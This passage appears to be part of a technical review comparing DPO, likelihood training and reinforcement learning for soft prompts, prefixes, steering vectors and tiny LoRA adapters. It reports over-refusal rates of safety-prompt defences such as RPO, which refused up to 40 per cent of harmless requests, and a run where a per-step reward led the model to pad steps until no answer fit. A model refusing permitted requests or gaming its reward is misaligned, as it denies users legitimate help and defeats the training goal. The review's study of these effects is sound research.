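Several studies have trained the same kind of LoRA with both losses. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the same comparison for an ordinary soft prompt or prefix in a text-generating model. Existing experiments show that DPO can train a prompt, but not whether it does so better than the likelihood loss.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained PrefixMemory-Tuning, a redesign of prefix tuning, with the likelihood loss, DPO and SimPO, but used different data for the likelihood loss. *Aligner* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a single prefix-like vector with the likelihood loss on one task and DPO on another. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained safety prompts with DPO alone. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and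 colleagues, 2024) also used only DPO, and trained the language model together with the prompts.

| Study | Trained part | Losses | Obstacle to a clean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Replacement for a prefix | Likelihood, DPO, SimPO | Different data for the likelihood loss |
| Zhou and colleagues | One vector shared by all layers | Likelihood, DPO | Different data, task and test |
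| Chen and colleagues | Soft prompts mixed by a router | DPO | No likelihood run |
| Li and colleagues | Soft prompts for each user, and the whole model | DPO | No likelihood run, backbone not frozen |

Two other studies change only the loss on soft prompts, but neither compares a chosen response with a rejected one. *Improved Universal Sentence Embeddings with Prompt-based Contrastive Learning and Energy-based Learning* (2022) adds a pairwise loss with a margin when training prompts for BERT, which turns sentences into vectors. The average score on seven similarity tests rose from 81.53 to 81.94 with the best margin and fell to 81.36 with the worst. In *Selective Prompting Tuning for Personalized Conversations with LLMs* (2024), removing a loss that matches conversations with suitable prompts lowered every measure of response quality.

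### How DPO trains a prompt

For a soft prompt, DPO's reference model is the same frozen network without the learned vectors. HiRoute therefore runs the network on each response twice, once with the vectors in its input and once without, and puts the differences in log-probability into the usual DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$. The optimiser changes only the prompt vectors, but the gradient has to pass back through all the frozen layers to reach them, so each step takes nearly as much computation as a step of LoRA, however short the prompt.

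The likelihood loss for the same prompt uses only the chosen response's log-probability with the vectors. The DPO run already computes this, so the missing comparison would take very little new code.

Chen and colleagues put the vectors after the user's request, just before the marker that opens the model's turn. Tokens in these models attend only to what comes before them, so the vectors can draw on the request but can't change how the model processes it. A soft prompt at the front affects how the model processes every later token, including the request.

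The vectors start as random numbers, so the margin may not start at zero. This could weaken DPO's training signal, as the section on gradients described, but DPO still worked here. A single shared prompt raised the proportion of safe answers from 54.0 to 91.5 per cent on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 62.7 to 93.0 per cent on Zephyr-7B. A better starting point might still have helped.

### HiRoute's routed safety prompts

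The single shared prompt made the models safer but often led them to give bare refusals. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave Mistral's safe answers 5.3 out of 10 for helpfulness. A mixture of specialised prompts scored 7.4, but only 71.0 per cent of its answers were safe. HiRoute combines the two approaches.

HiRoute uses a small router network to estimate, from the frozen model's final hidden states, the probability that a request is safe. If that probability is above 0.95, the model answers without any learned prompt. Otherwise the router scores the request for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Each kind of risk has its own prompt of five vectors. HiRoute averages the four prompts using these weights, then appends a shared prompt of 15 vectors.

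In models of width 4,096, the 35 trained vectors contain 143,360 numbers. Chen and colleagues first trained the router on labelled requests with a classification loss, then froze it. They then used DPO to train the shared prompt on 1,200 general pairs and the specialised prompts on 1,000 pairs from the four categories, alternating between the two.

They compared HiRoute with three other prompt-based defences. RPO optimises a defensive text prompt. DRO trains a continuous prompt, using a direction in the model's hidden states associated with refusal. ACD learns one safe and one adversarial prompt and contrasts the model's predictions under each while generating. In each cell below, the first figure is the average percentage of safe answers on three benchmarks of harmful requests, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

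| Method | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned prompt | 53.2, 1.2 | 91.8, 1.3 | 40.2, 3.0 |
| ACD | 83.6, 15.5 | 94.8, 8.0 | 83.0, 14.5 |
| RPO | 91.5, 40.5 | 96.4, 23.3 | 91.9, 36.5 |
| DRO | 90.7, 18.0 | 96.2, 14.5 | 89.4, 16.8 |
| HiRoute | 93.2, 2.5 | 97.7, 3.0 | 94.8, 7.0 |

HiRoute is safer than DRO by 1.5 to 5.4 points and refuses far fewer harmless requests. But the two methods differ in their loss, routing and gate. The gate alone could explain most of the difference in refusals, since it lets harmless requests bypass the prompts. All the results come from one random seed, and the human check of the judge covered only 20 responses.

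The ablations on Mistral vary almost everything except the loss.

| What varies | Range tested | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total prompt length | 5 to 40 vectors | 78.1–93.2% |
| Division of 20 vectors between shared and specialised prompts | 11 and 9, to 19 and 1 | 85.5–93.7% |
| Ratio of shared to specialised updates | 1:3 to 3:1 | 75.0–93.9% |
| Order of training | Specialised prompts first, or alternating | 74.8%, 93.2% |
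| Shared prompt | Absent or present | 69.8%, 93.2% |

Each of these choices changes safety by 8 to 23 points, so comparing two losses at a single setting could easily be misleading. Increasing safety also sometimes lowered helpfulness. The helpfulness score was 6.3 at an update ratio of 3:1, compared with 7.4 at the chosen ratio of 2:1.

The missing control would train the same 35 vectors on the chosen responses alone. If the LoRA results carry over to prompts, which is a guess, DPO should do better than this control, because all three backbones are instruction-tuned and imitating the chosen responses in a safety dataset can make such models worse.

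### PrefixMemory-Tuning takes the prefix out of the softmax

An ordinary prefix competes with the text for attention because of the softmax, which turns similarity scores into attention shares that add up to one. Wang and colleagues remove this competition in three steps. They first separate the prefix's contribution from the text's and mix the two in fixed proportions. They then approximate the similarity between a query and a prefix key with a simple function $\phi$ applied to each. This turns the prefix's contribution into a product of $\phi(q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the token's query, and a matrix that sums up the whole prefix. Finally, they train that matrix, $M$, directly and drop the remaining normalisation. The attention output becomes

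$$o_i' = o_i + \phi(q_i)^{\top} M$$

The text's own contribution $o_i$ is now intact, and the added term doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. The main experiments set $\phi$ to ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and squeezes negative ones between −1 and 0.

PrefixMemory-Tuning has little in common with an ordinary prefix. If $\phi$ left the query unchanged, the added term would be a fixed matrix applied to the token's hidden state, much like a weight update. If $M$ starts at zero, the adapted model initially matches DPO's reference exactly, which an ordinary prefix can't do. The method also has 16.9 million trainable parameters on LLaMA2-7B, about as many as a rank-32 LoRA.

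To compare the losses, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 examples for each loss. The table gives the change in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

| Loss | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +0.49 | +0.76 |
| DPO | +3.52 | +4.66 |
| SimPO | +1.24 | +1.74 |

DPO gives the largest improvement for both designs, but the likelihood row differs from the other two in data as well as loss. The likelihood runs used Magpie-Ultra, a set of instructions with answers, while the preference runs used pairs from UltraFeedback. The learning rate may also have favoured DPO, because the single rate listed in an appendix, 0.00002, is a tenth of the rate Thakkar and colleagues used for likelihood training with LoRA and 40 per cent of their rate for DPO.

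Comparing the two designs is safer, since both used the same data for any given loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage over LoRA is strongest with preference losses. This is true in percentage points, with a lead of 0.27 for the likelihood loss, 0.50 for SimPO and 1.14 for DPO. The order reverses in relative terms, as the improvement is 55 per cent larger than LoRA's with the likelihood loss, 40 per cent with SimPO and 32 per cent with DPO. The differences may also be partly noise, as AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions.

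PrefixMemory-Tuning achieved the study's largest lead over LoRA with likelihood training. After training on 50,000 examples to criticise flawed mathematical solutions, it scored 62.5 per cent on the Minerva-Math test, against 23.9 per cent for LoRA. So there's no sign that this design needs a preference loss to do well.

Wang and colleagues did not include ordinary prefix tuning in the alignment experiment. They tested it only with the likelihood loss, on three classification tasks with one training example per class. Averaged over the tasks and two models, it scored 21 points below LoRA and 29 below PrefixMemory-Tuning. There is no comparable figure for an ordinary prefix trained with DPO.

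### One vector for every layer

Aligner also computes attention to its trained vectors separately from attention to the text. Every layer uses its own frozen weights to turn the same vectors into keys and values, then scales the result by a trained gate and adds it to the attention output. With a single vector, the softmax always gives it a weight of 1, so every token in a layer is shifted in the same direction. The method then amounts to adding a steering vector in each layer, with all of them derived from about 5,000 trained numbers.

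The gates start at zero, so the model starts out identical to the reference. While the gates are zero, the gradient for the vector is also zero, so the first update changes only the gates, just as the first update of a LoRA changes only one of its two matrices.

Zhou and colleagues first trained with the likelihood loss on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. GPT-4 scored the resulting answers against those of a LoRA with about 4 million parameters, where 0.5 means a draw.

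| Model | One vector against LoRA | Ten vectors against LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.463 | 0.506 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.406 | 0.456 |

The test has 80 questions, which makes each score uncertain by about ±0.08. Only the single vector on the 13B model is clearly behind.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues used DPO on 160,000 samples from a safety dataset and found the single vector about as good as LoRA. The difference between the two experiments could mean that a preference loss suits very small parametrisations. It could also come from the change in task, from answering general questions to responding safely, since safe behaviour may be easier to bring out with a small change. HiRoute's shared prompt supports the second explanation, since it made most answers safe on its own.

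### Learning one user's preferences

Preference data suits per-user soft prompts because people disagree about which response is better. Li and colleagues place ten trained vectors before each user's input, made up of a shared part and a personal offset. Half of their loss is DPO with the user's own vectors. The other half is DPO on the same pairs with only the shared part, which the model then uses for users who weren't in the training data. The reference model gets no vectors.

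The first experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and ten simulated users. Seven users always preferred the longer of two summaries, and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries.

Since all the users share one network, only their prompt vectors can account for this difference, so DPO stored a preference in those vectors. But the network was learning to respond to them at the same time, which a frozen network can't do.

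A likelihood loss would probably not have produced the empty summaries. A prompt trained on the shorter summary of each pair would learn to write summaries of about that length. DPO rewards the direction of the preference, and it made the summaries shorter than any in the data. Li and colleagues count the empty summary as correct, because a user who always prefers less text would prefer none, but the likelihood loss would be the better choice for a real reader.

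In a second experiment, six simulated users differed in the expertise, detail and style they wanted. The personalised 7-billion-parameter model won 88.9 per cent of comparisons with the starting model and 90.9 per cent with a model trained by ordinary DPO on everyone's pairs together. It won 70.2 per cent against the starting model when that model's prompt included each user's preferences. These results show that personalisation helps, but none of the baselines used user vectors trained with the likelihood loss.

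The third experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and real preferences from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants. The personalised models won 60.5 to 61.8 per cent of comparisons with the chosen responses. Likelihood training aims to reproduce those responses, and a model that did so perfectly could only tie with them. The result is weak evidence for DPO, because Li and colleagues used only 76 test cases and counted every tie as a win for both sides.

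### Training problems that can look like effects of the loss

Prompts and prefixes are often hard to train under any loss. Zhou and colleagues report that ordinary prompt tuning gave no meaningful responses despite many attempts. They tried more than one loss, so the failure is harder to blame on the choice of loss.

Slow convergence probably caused some failures. AdamW changes each trained parameter by roughly the learning rate or less at every update. At the rate of 0.00002 that Wang and colleagues list, the 4,000 updates of their classification runs could change a prefix parameter by about 0.08. Wu and colleagues trained steering vectors at rates of 0.04 and 0.08, so one or two of their updates could produce the same change. The low rate may have limited the ordinary prefix more than its architecture did. LoRA had the same disadvantage, though, since its best rate for likelihood training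 is usually about 0.001.

HiRoute's prompts may also have been undertrained. Six passes through 1,200 pairs in batches of four make 1,800 updates, which at a learning rate of 0.00005 can move each number in a prompt by about 0.09. That is a large change if the random starting values are around 0.02, but a small one if they are around 1. Safety was still rising as the shared prompt received a larger share of the updates, as one would expect if it needed more training.

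The starting values matter for both losses. *Learning How to Ask* (2021) trained soft prompts to retrieve facts from language models. For every combination of model, dataset and measure, the best system started from real phrases mined from text. A bad start could make DPO look worse than it is if it weakens DPO's training signal, as the section on gradients suggested.

More vectors don't reliably help either. In HiRoute, safety rose from 78.1 per cent with five vectors to 93.2 with 20, then fell to 81.6 with 40, though some of this may be chance because the results come from a single seed. Wang and colleagues measured how similar a model's hidden states remained to those of the backbone on questions unrelated to the training task, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. The similarity was 0.880 with a prefix of 16 positions, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64, compared with 0.998 for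 LoRA. DPO compares the model with the backbone without the prefix and the likelihood loss doesn't, so the best length could differ between the two losses.

A fair test could use HiRoute's shared prompt and its 1,200 pairs. It would initialize the vectors from the embeddings of a written safety instruction, then train one copy on the chosen responses with the likelihood loss and another on the pairs with DPO. Each loss would need its own search over learning rates, prompt lengths and numbers of updates, and the final comparison would need several seeds. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on two consumer graphics cards, so compute shouldn't be an obstacle.

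## How many trainable parameters each loss needs

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's arithmetic by training only 13 parameters, while imitating written solutions with a likelihood loss gains much less with the same number. Like a preference loss, this kind of reinforcement learning contrasts better and worse responses. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the update makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. But these answers are on-policy, meaning the model being trained has just written them, while the likelihood loss trains on text from elsewhere. The difference in gains could therefore come from the loss or from the source of the text.

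### TinyLoRA shrinks the update without moving it

Even at rank 1, its smallest setting, ordinary LoRA trains two vectors for every weight matrix, or about 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) goes far below this with TinyLoRA, which builds its update from directions already present in the frozen matrix.

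A singular value decomposition splits a matrix $W$ into simple rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. TinyLoRA takes the largest $r$ of them, written $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, puts a small matrix $Q$ in the middle and adds the result to the frozen matrix:

$$W + U \Sigma Q V^{\top}, \qquad Q = v_1 P_1 + \cdots + v_u P_u$$

Each $P_i$ is a fixed random $r \times r$ matrix, so only the coefficients $v_1, \ldots, v_u$ are trained. Morris and colleagues set $r$ to 2 because larger values did worse. If all the weight matrices in the network share the same coefficients, the whole model has $u$ trainable parameters. With $u = 1$, training can only move the weights along one random line.

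Qwen2.5-7B has seven adapted matrices in each of its 28 layers, and TinyLoRA's 13 shared coefficients change all 196 of them. A steering vector on Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 parameters but acts at a single layer. LoRA-XS, which trains every entry of $Q$ directly, falls between TinyLoRA and LoRA in parameter count. A sweep through these three methods changes the number of parameters while keeping the update in the weight matrices, which comparisons between families can't do.

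### The sweep on arithmetic problems

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 math word problems in GSM8K. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), sampling four answers to each problem and giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO weights each answer's gradient by how far its reward is from the group's average. They tried seven learning rates at each size and averaged results over three random seeds.

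| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The likelihood loss works best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues also write that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance. That ratio is hard to reconcile with a million parameters if reinforcement learning needs only 120. The parameter count at which the two losses perform equally well is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

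The baseline is uncertain too. A second table in the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, and at 91.8 after reinforcement learning trained 13 parameters on harder problems. The prompt or the scoring may differ between the two experiments. If 88.2 per cent is the fairer baseline, most of the 15-point gain from 13 parameters disappears, and training with the likelihood loss made the model worse. That would be unsurprising, because GSM8K's written solutions are brief and an instruction-tuned model usually reasons at more length. Reinforcement learning would still lead by 8 points at 13 parameters and 11 at 120, as long as both losses were tested the same way.

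Learning rates could explain part of that lead. The highest rate in the sweep was 0.0002, a fifth of the rate that *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found best for LoRA with the likelihood loss. However, a rate for shared coefficients isn't directly comparable.

On six mathematics benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 40.3 per cent before fine-tuning and 55.2 per cent after full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Training only 13 parameters gave 66 per cent of that gain, and training 196 gave 87 per cent. The mathematics version of the model needed more parameters, with 196 giving 29 per cent of the gain and 392 giving 70 per cent. Morris and colleagues report no training runs with a likelihood loss on these benchmarks.

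The results also depend on the backbone. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters, and Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tests TinyLoRA on ten models from four families and reports that, with GRPO, it keeps most of the gain from full fine-tuning on the Qwen2.5 models. Thirteen parameters may be enough only when the backbone can already nearly do the task.

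### Likelihood training can also work with few parameters

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 with the likelihood loss, on one dataset of general instructions and another of long reasoning. High ranks learned as fast as full fine-tuning throughout. Low ranks kept up at first and then fell behind, with lower ranks falling behind sooner. With reinforcement learning on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. These reinforcement learning runs used Llama-3.1-8B, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen's pretraining.

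The likelihood sweep measured how well the model predicted new text, which is a demanding test. The results differ for benchmark accuracy. In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained the base Llama-3.1-8B model on the same instruction dataset with the likelihood loss. They used LoRA and DiReFT, a simpler relative of LoReFT that adds $B^{\top}(Ah + b)$ to the hidden state. The table gives average benchmark scores for versions that act on every token. The model scored 13.9 before fine-tuning.

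| Family | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 49.6 | 48.9 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| DiReFT | 46.4 | 50.6 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

LoRA did as well at rank 1 as at rank 64. Rank-1 DiReFT, which has about 262,000 parameters if it edits all 32 layers, achieved 84 per cent of the largest gain in the table. Learning to answer benchmark questions from a large dataset takes far fewer parameters than fitting the dataset's wording, so the likelihood loss doesn't always need a million parameters.

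Among adapters of similar size, placement matters in both likelihood training and reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA on the attention matrices alone, with 250 million parameters, did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone, with 240 million. Attention-only LoRA also did worse in reinforcement learning. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues varied which tokens the adapters acted on. After likelihood training, adapters that acted only on the prompt predicted text less well than those that acted on all tokens, though a higher rank made up for it. After reinforcement learning, the prompt-only adapters matched the all-token ones on MATH and a coding test, but not on GSM8K.

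### The argument from information

Morris et al. and Thinking Machines Lab give the same explanation for the difference between the losses. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, however long the answer is. A demonstration carries roughly one bit per token, and the likelihood loss trains the model to learn all of it, including incidental choices of wording. A small adapter should therefore be able to store the information from the rewards, but not the information from a thousand demonstrations.

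Thinking Machines Lab also gives a more formal version. The gradient from one sampled answer is $G = S \cdot A$, where $S$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and $A$ is its reward minus the group's average. The model draws the answer from its own probabilities, so $S$ contains no information about which answers the reward function $R$ favours. All of that information comes through the single number $A$:

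$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

The left side is the information that the gradient carries about the reward function, given earlier training. The right side is the entropy of $A$, which is about one bit when an answer is marked only right or wrong. In the MATH experiment, about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide at most 320,000 bits. Networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 LoRA can store about 6 million bits, far more than the data provides.

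The count explains why rank 1 is enough, but not why 13 parameters are. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits. The GSM8K run produced 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 rewards over its three passes, hundreds of times more than the adapter could store, so the improvement itself must need very little information, however much the rewards could have supplied.

Experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues support this. They replaced the gradient with Bayesian optimisation, which tries values for the coefficients, counts how many problems the model solves with them, and uses the counts to choose the next values. On the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this search passed GRPO's final accuracy after an average of about 2,000 answers, which provide at most 2,000 bits, while GRPO used 101,000 answers. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because both methods were tested on the model's single most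 probable answer, which GRPO can't train for directly.

The argument also leads to a wrong prediction about concept steering. Seventy-two chosen responses of up to 128 tokens contain up to 9,216 tokens, so at one bit per token they could hold about twice as much information as a vector of 2,304 numbers can store. Even the smallest rank-4 LoRA in Wu and colleagues' experiments has more than enough capacity. If the argument were right, the likelihood loss would hurt the vector more than the LoRA, and switching to a preference loss would help the vector more. In their results, the two gained almost the same amount from the switch on Gemma-2, and the vector did better than the LoRA under both losses on the larger Gemma-3 models.

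### Does the argument cover DPO?

DPO's label is a single bit per pair, so one might expect DPO to need as few parameters as reinforcement learning. Call the two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let the label $\ell$ be $+1$ if the first is the chosen one and $-1$ otherwise. With $\mu = \beta[\Delta(y_1) - \Delta(y_2)]$, the DPO gradient is

$$-\beta\,\ell\,\sigma(-\ell\mu)\,\big[g(y_1) - g(y_2)\big]$$

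The label affects only the factor in front of the bracket, and that factor can take two values. If the model sampled both responses itself, the bracket contains no information about which one people prefer, so each pair supplies at most one bit, by the same reasoning as for reinforcement learning.

This step fails when the responses come from another source. In the steering data, GPT-4o-mini wrote every chosen response to contain the concept. A reader could work out the concept from the two responses alone, so the label adds almost nothing. The bracket then carries information about the target through every token, as a demonstration does.

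DPO on a fixed dataset also repeats the same wording in every epoch, so the adapter can use its capacity to memorise it. Reinforcement learning draws new answers throughout training, so chance features of the wording tend to cancel out, as Morris and colleagues point out. If this reasoning is right, DPO on fresh samples from the model should need about as few parameters as reinforcement learning, and DPO on fixed pairs should need more.

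The earlier LoRA comparisons can't test this, because Thakkar and colleagues changed both the rank and which matrices they adapted, and the main GPT-2 experiment compared only one rank with full fine-tuning.

### Separating the loss from the source of the text

Morris and colleagues changed the loss and the source of the training text at the same time, and they note that likelihood training might behave differently on the model's own outputs. A short calculation shows why it should. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given problem correctly. If one samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with the likelihood loss, the first step follows, on average,

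$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,g(y)$$

Reinforcement learning with the average reward subtracted follows

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big(R(y) - p\big)\,g(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,g(y)$$

The subtracted part is zero because $g(y)$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. The two directions are therefore the same for each problem, and only the weight on the problem differs. Labeling a sample right or wrong also takes only one bit, so likelihood training has no disadvantage here under the information argument. Demonstrations carry many bits because someone other than the model wrote them.

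Morris and colleagues used the dataset's written solutions as demonstrations in their experiment, but in their theoretical argument they assume, for simplicity, that the demonstrations are the model's own correct answers. Under that assumption, likelihood training would start in the same direction as reinforcement learning, even with 13 parameters. Its gradients would be noisier because it ignores the wrong answers, and it would later diverge from reinforcement learning unless someone kept drawing new samples.

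*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project at Stanford by Gernitis, keeps the training text on-policy and varies how much information the reward provides. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH using GRPO with three kinds of reward: one per answer, for correctness; one per reasoning step, from a model that judges whether the step looks sound; and one per token, based on how much more probable the token was under a larger model, Qwen3-8B, than under the model being trained. The third kind, called on-policy distillation, trains the smaller model to imitate the larger one on text the smaller model wrote. The table gives the proportion of 100 test problems solved, averaged over three seeds. Before this training, the model scored 0.375.

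| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer | 0.550 | 0.467 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Per step, at its peak | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.483 |
| Per token | 0.427 | 0.407 | 0.430 | 0.420 |

Rank 1 was about as good as full fine-tuning with all three rewards. The dip at rank 4 in the first row shows roughly how noisy the results are. With one reward per step, every run later fell to almost zero because the model learned to add more and more steps until it ran out of room for an answer.

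Gernitis concludes that the information argument is false, but the runs were probably too short to test it. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 answers per update and at most 1,536 tokens per answer, for a maximum of about 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 LoRA on this model has about 1.1 million parameters, calculated from the model's dimensions, and can store about 2.2 million bits. Even at one bit per token, distillation could hardly have filled the adapter. An adapter of TinyLoRA's size would test the argument properly.

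The result does show that imitation can work at rank 1 when the text is on-policy, though the gain was only about five points. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that rank made little difference at higher ranks. Combining rewards with on-policy distillation on GSM8K gave a mean reward between 0.824 and 0.844 for every LoRA rank from 8 to 128.

### Small adapters can imitate a model trained by reinforcement learning

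A small adapter can learn to copy a model that reinforcement learning has improved, so imitation doesn't inherently need many parameters. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-32 LoRA on the attention matrices to match the improved model's token probabilities on that model's answers to 100 problems. The LoRA matched the improved model's accuracy on MATH and GSM8K for all four pairs of models they tested. It had 0.27 to 0.49 per cent of the backbone's parameters, which is small by most standards but still millions more than 13.

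The improved model may be easy to copy because it differs little from the backbone. Given the same text so far, it ranked a different next token first at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions, and that token was almost always among the backbone's top five. Akgül and colleagues also replaced the backbone's token with the improved model's wherever the two disagreed, and recovered the full gain in accuracy. This test is less informative than it looks, because both models always picked their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement was bound to reproduce the improved model's answers.

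Akgül and colleagues then did without reinforcement learning. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples a few hundred answers from the backbone once and keeps the problems that the backbone solves only some of the time. It then contrasts right and wrong answers at the tokens where the backbone was most uncertain. They report that it matches or exceeds full reinforcement learning on three model families. If so, sampling the model's own text once is enough, at least for this kind of task. Because the method still contrasts good and bad answers, we can't tell from it whether the likelihood loss would do as well on the same samples.

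Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) offer a related explanation for LoRA's success in reinforcement learning in *Tina*. They used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason, raising its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 23.3 to 43.3 per cent for about nine dollars. They hypothesise that LoRA quickly adapts the model to the reasoning format that earns rewards, without changing its knowledge.

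### Constant vectors in image models and language models

Image and video generators allow a check outside language. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* uses 188 steering vectors on one image model, with about 290,000 parameters in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA that reinforcement learning had trained on that model. In most of the experiments, the vectors are trained without a reward, by regression to reproduce the outputs of a model that reinforcement learning has already improved. On six image models, they recovered 90 to 96 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

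The earlier comparison between the vectors and a LoRA of the same size trained both with this regression. It therefore measures how well each can reproduce a finished result, not how either would train under reinforcement learning. The vectors fell detectably behind the LoRA only when the model they were imitating had learned to draw a new subject through supervised fine-tuning. On four publicly available models of this kind, the vectors recovered 73 to 95 per cent of the gain in likeness. Both methods learned by imitation in every case, so the loss that trained them can't explain the difference.

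A separate experiment trained the vectors directly by reinforcement learning, starting from zero. The vectors achieved 104.6 per cent of the LoRA's gain in rendering text and 103.6 per cent of its gain in human preference scores. The study used policy-gradient methods, the same class as GRPO, and did not test preference optimisation, so the results can't be assumed to hold for DPO.

Similar results exist for language models. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. Vakada and colleagues did the same with rewards that need no labelled answers.

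## What each loss leaves in the trained parameters

For the same concept, the likelihood loss and RePS produce steering vectors that point in similar directions. But the vectors trained with the likelihood loss are better at detecting the concept in text, and the two kinds break the model's output differently when applied too strongly. Some researchers claim that DPO's effect on a model is close to adding a single vector. If so, small parametrisations should lose little under DPO.

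### Similar directions, different behaviour

Wu and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They plot the values for all concepts and describe them as high, but give no average. For comparison, two random vectors of 2,304 numbers, the width of Gemma-2-2B, typically have a cosine about 0.02 away from zero.

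The similarity is expected because the two losses should initially push the vector in nearly the same direction on these pairs, and the positive half of RePS is close to a weighted likelihood loss.

A second comparison uses the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The scores show which tokens the vector would make more or less likely if it went straight to the model's output. For vectors at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens ranked similarly under both losses. But the lens skips the layers after 20, so it would miss any effect that depends on them, such as one that works through later tokens' attention.

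A steering vector can also serve as a detector, since a high inner product between the vector and a text's hidden states suggests that the concept is present. Wu and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. The likelihood vectors did better on average. This difference must come from the vectors' direction, because making a vector longer multiplies all its scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

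The result is also slightly surprising, because the negative half of RePS trains the model to answer normally once the vector's direction is removed from the hidden states. That should favour a direction that is present in text about the concept and absent from ordinary text, which is what a detector needs.

The RePS and likelihood vectors fail differently at a steering factor of 40, twice the largest used in training. In the published example, the question is which herbs one can dry, and the concept is positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. Neither output answers the question. The RePS vector produces fragments such as "a joyous gathering that brings delight", while the likelihood vector produces mostly commas, repetitions of "is" and single words such as "joyful". Wu and colleagues report the same contrast for all concepts.

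### Does RePS learn a direction for whole sequences?

Wu and colleagues conclude that RePS vectors encode directions at the level of sequences, whereas likelihood vectors stay closer to the embeddings of individual words. The high cosine between them doesn't rule this out, because steering multiplies a small difference in direction by a large factor. If the cosine were 0.95 (an invented value) and both shifts had the same length, the difference between the shifts would be $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$ times that length. Wu and colleagues chose their factors to make the shift roughly as long as a typical hidden state, so the two steered states would differ by nearly a third of a typical hidden state's length.

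The failure example is still weak evidence for the interpretation. Both vectors were multiplied by 40, but the size of the shift also depends on the vector's length. If one vector has length 20 and the other 30, the shifts are 800 and 1,200, and the larger shift might produce worse text whichever loss was used. The RePS vector on the 2B model also had six times as many training updates, which could explain the difference. A fair comparison would use shifts of equal size and train the likelihood vector for as long as the RePS one.

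The judge's fluency marks fall similarly for both losses as the factor rises. This is consistent with the difference in failures, because a scale of 0, 1 and 2 is too coarse to separate two kinds of nonsense. But the more phrase-like failures bring no visible gain in the benchmark score.

Wu and colleagues used one random seed for the main experiments, so they have no baseline for how similar two vectors are when the loss is the same and only the seed changes. If the cosine between those vectors is also 0.95, the difference between the losses is no larger than ordinary variation between runs.

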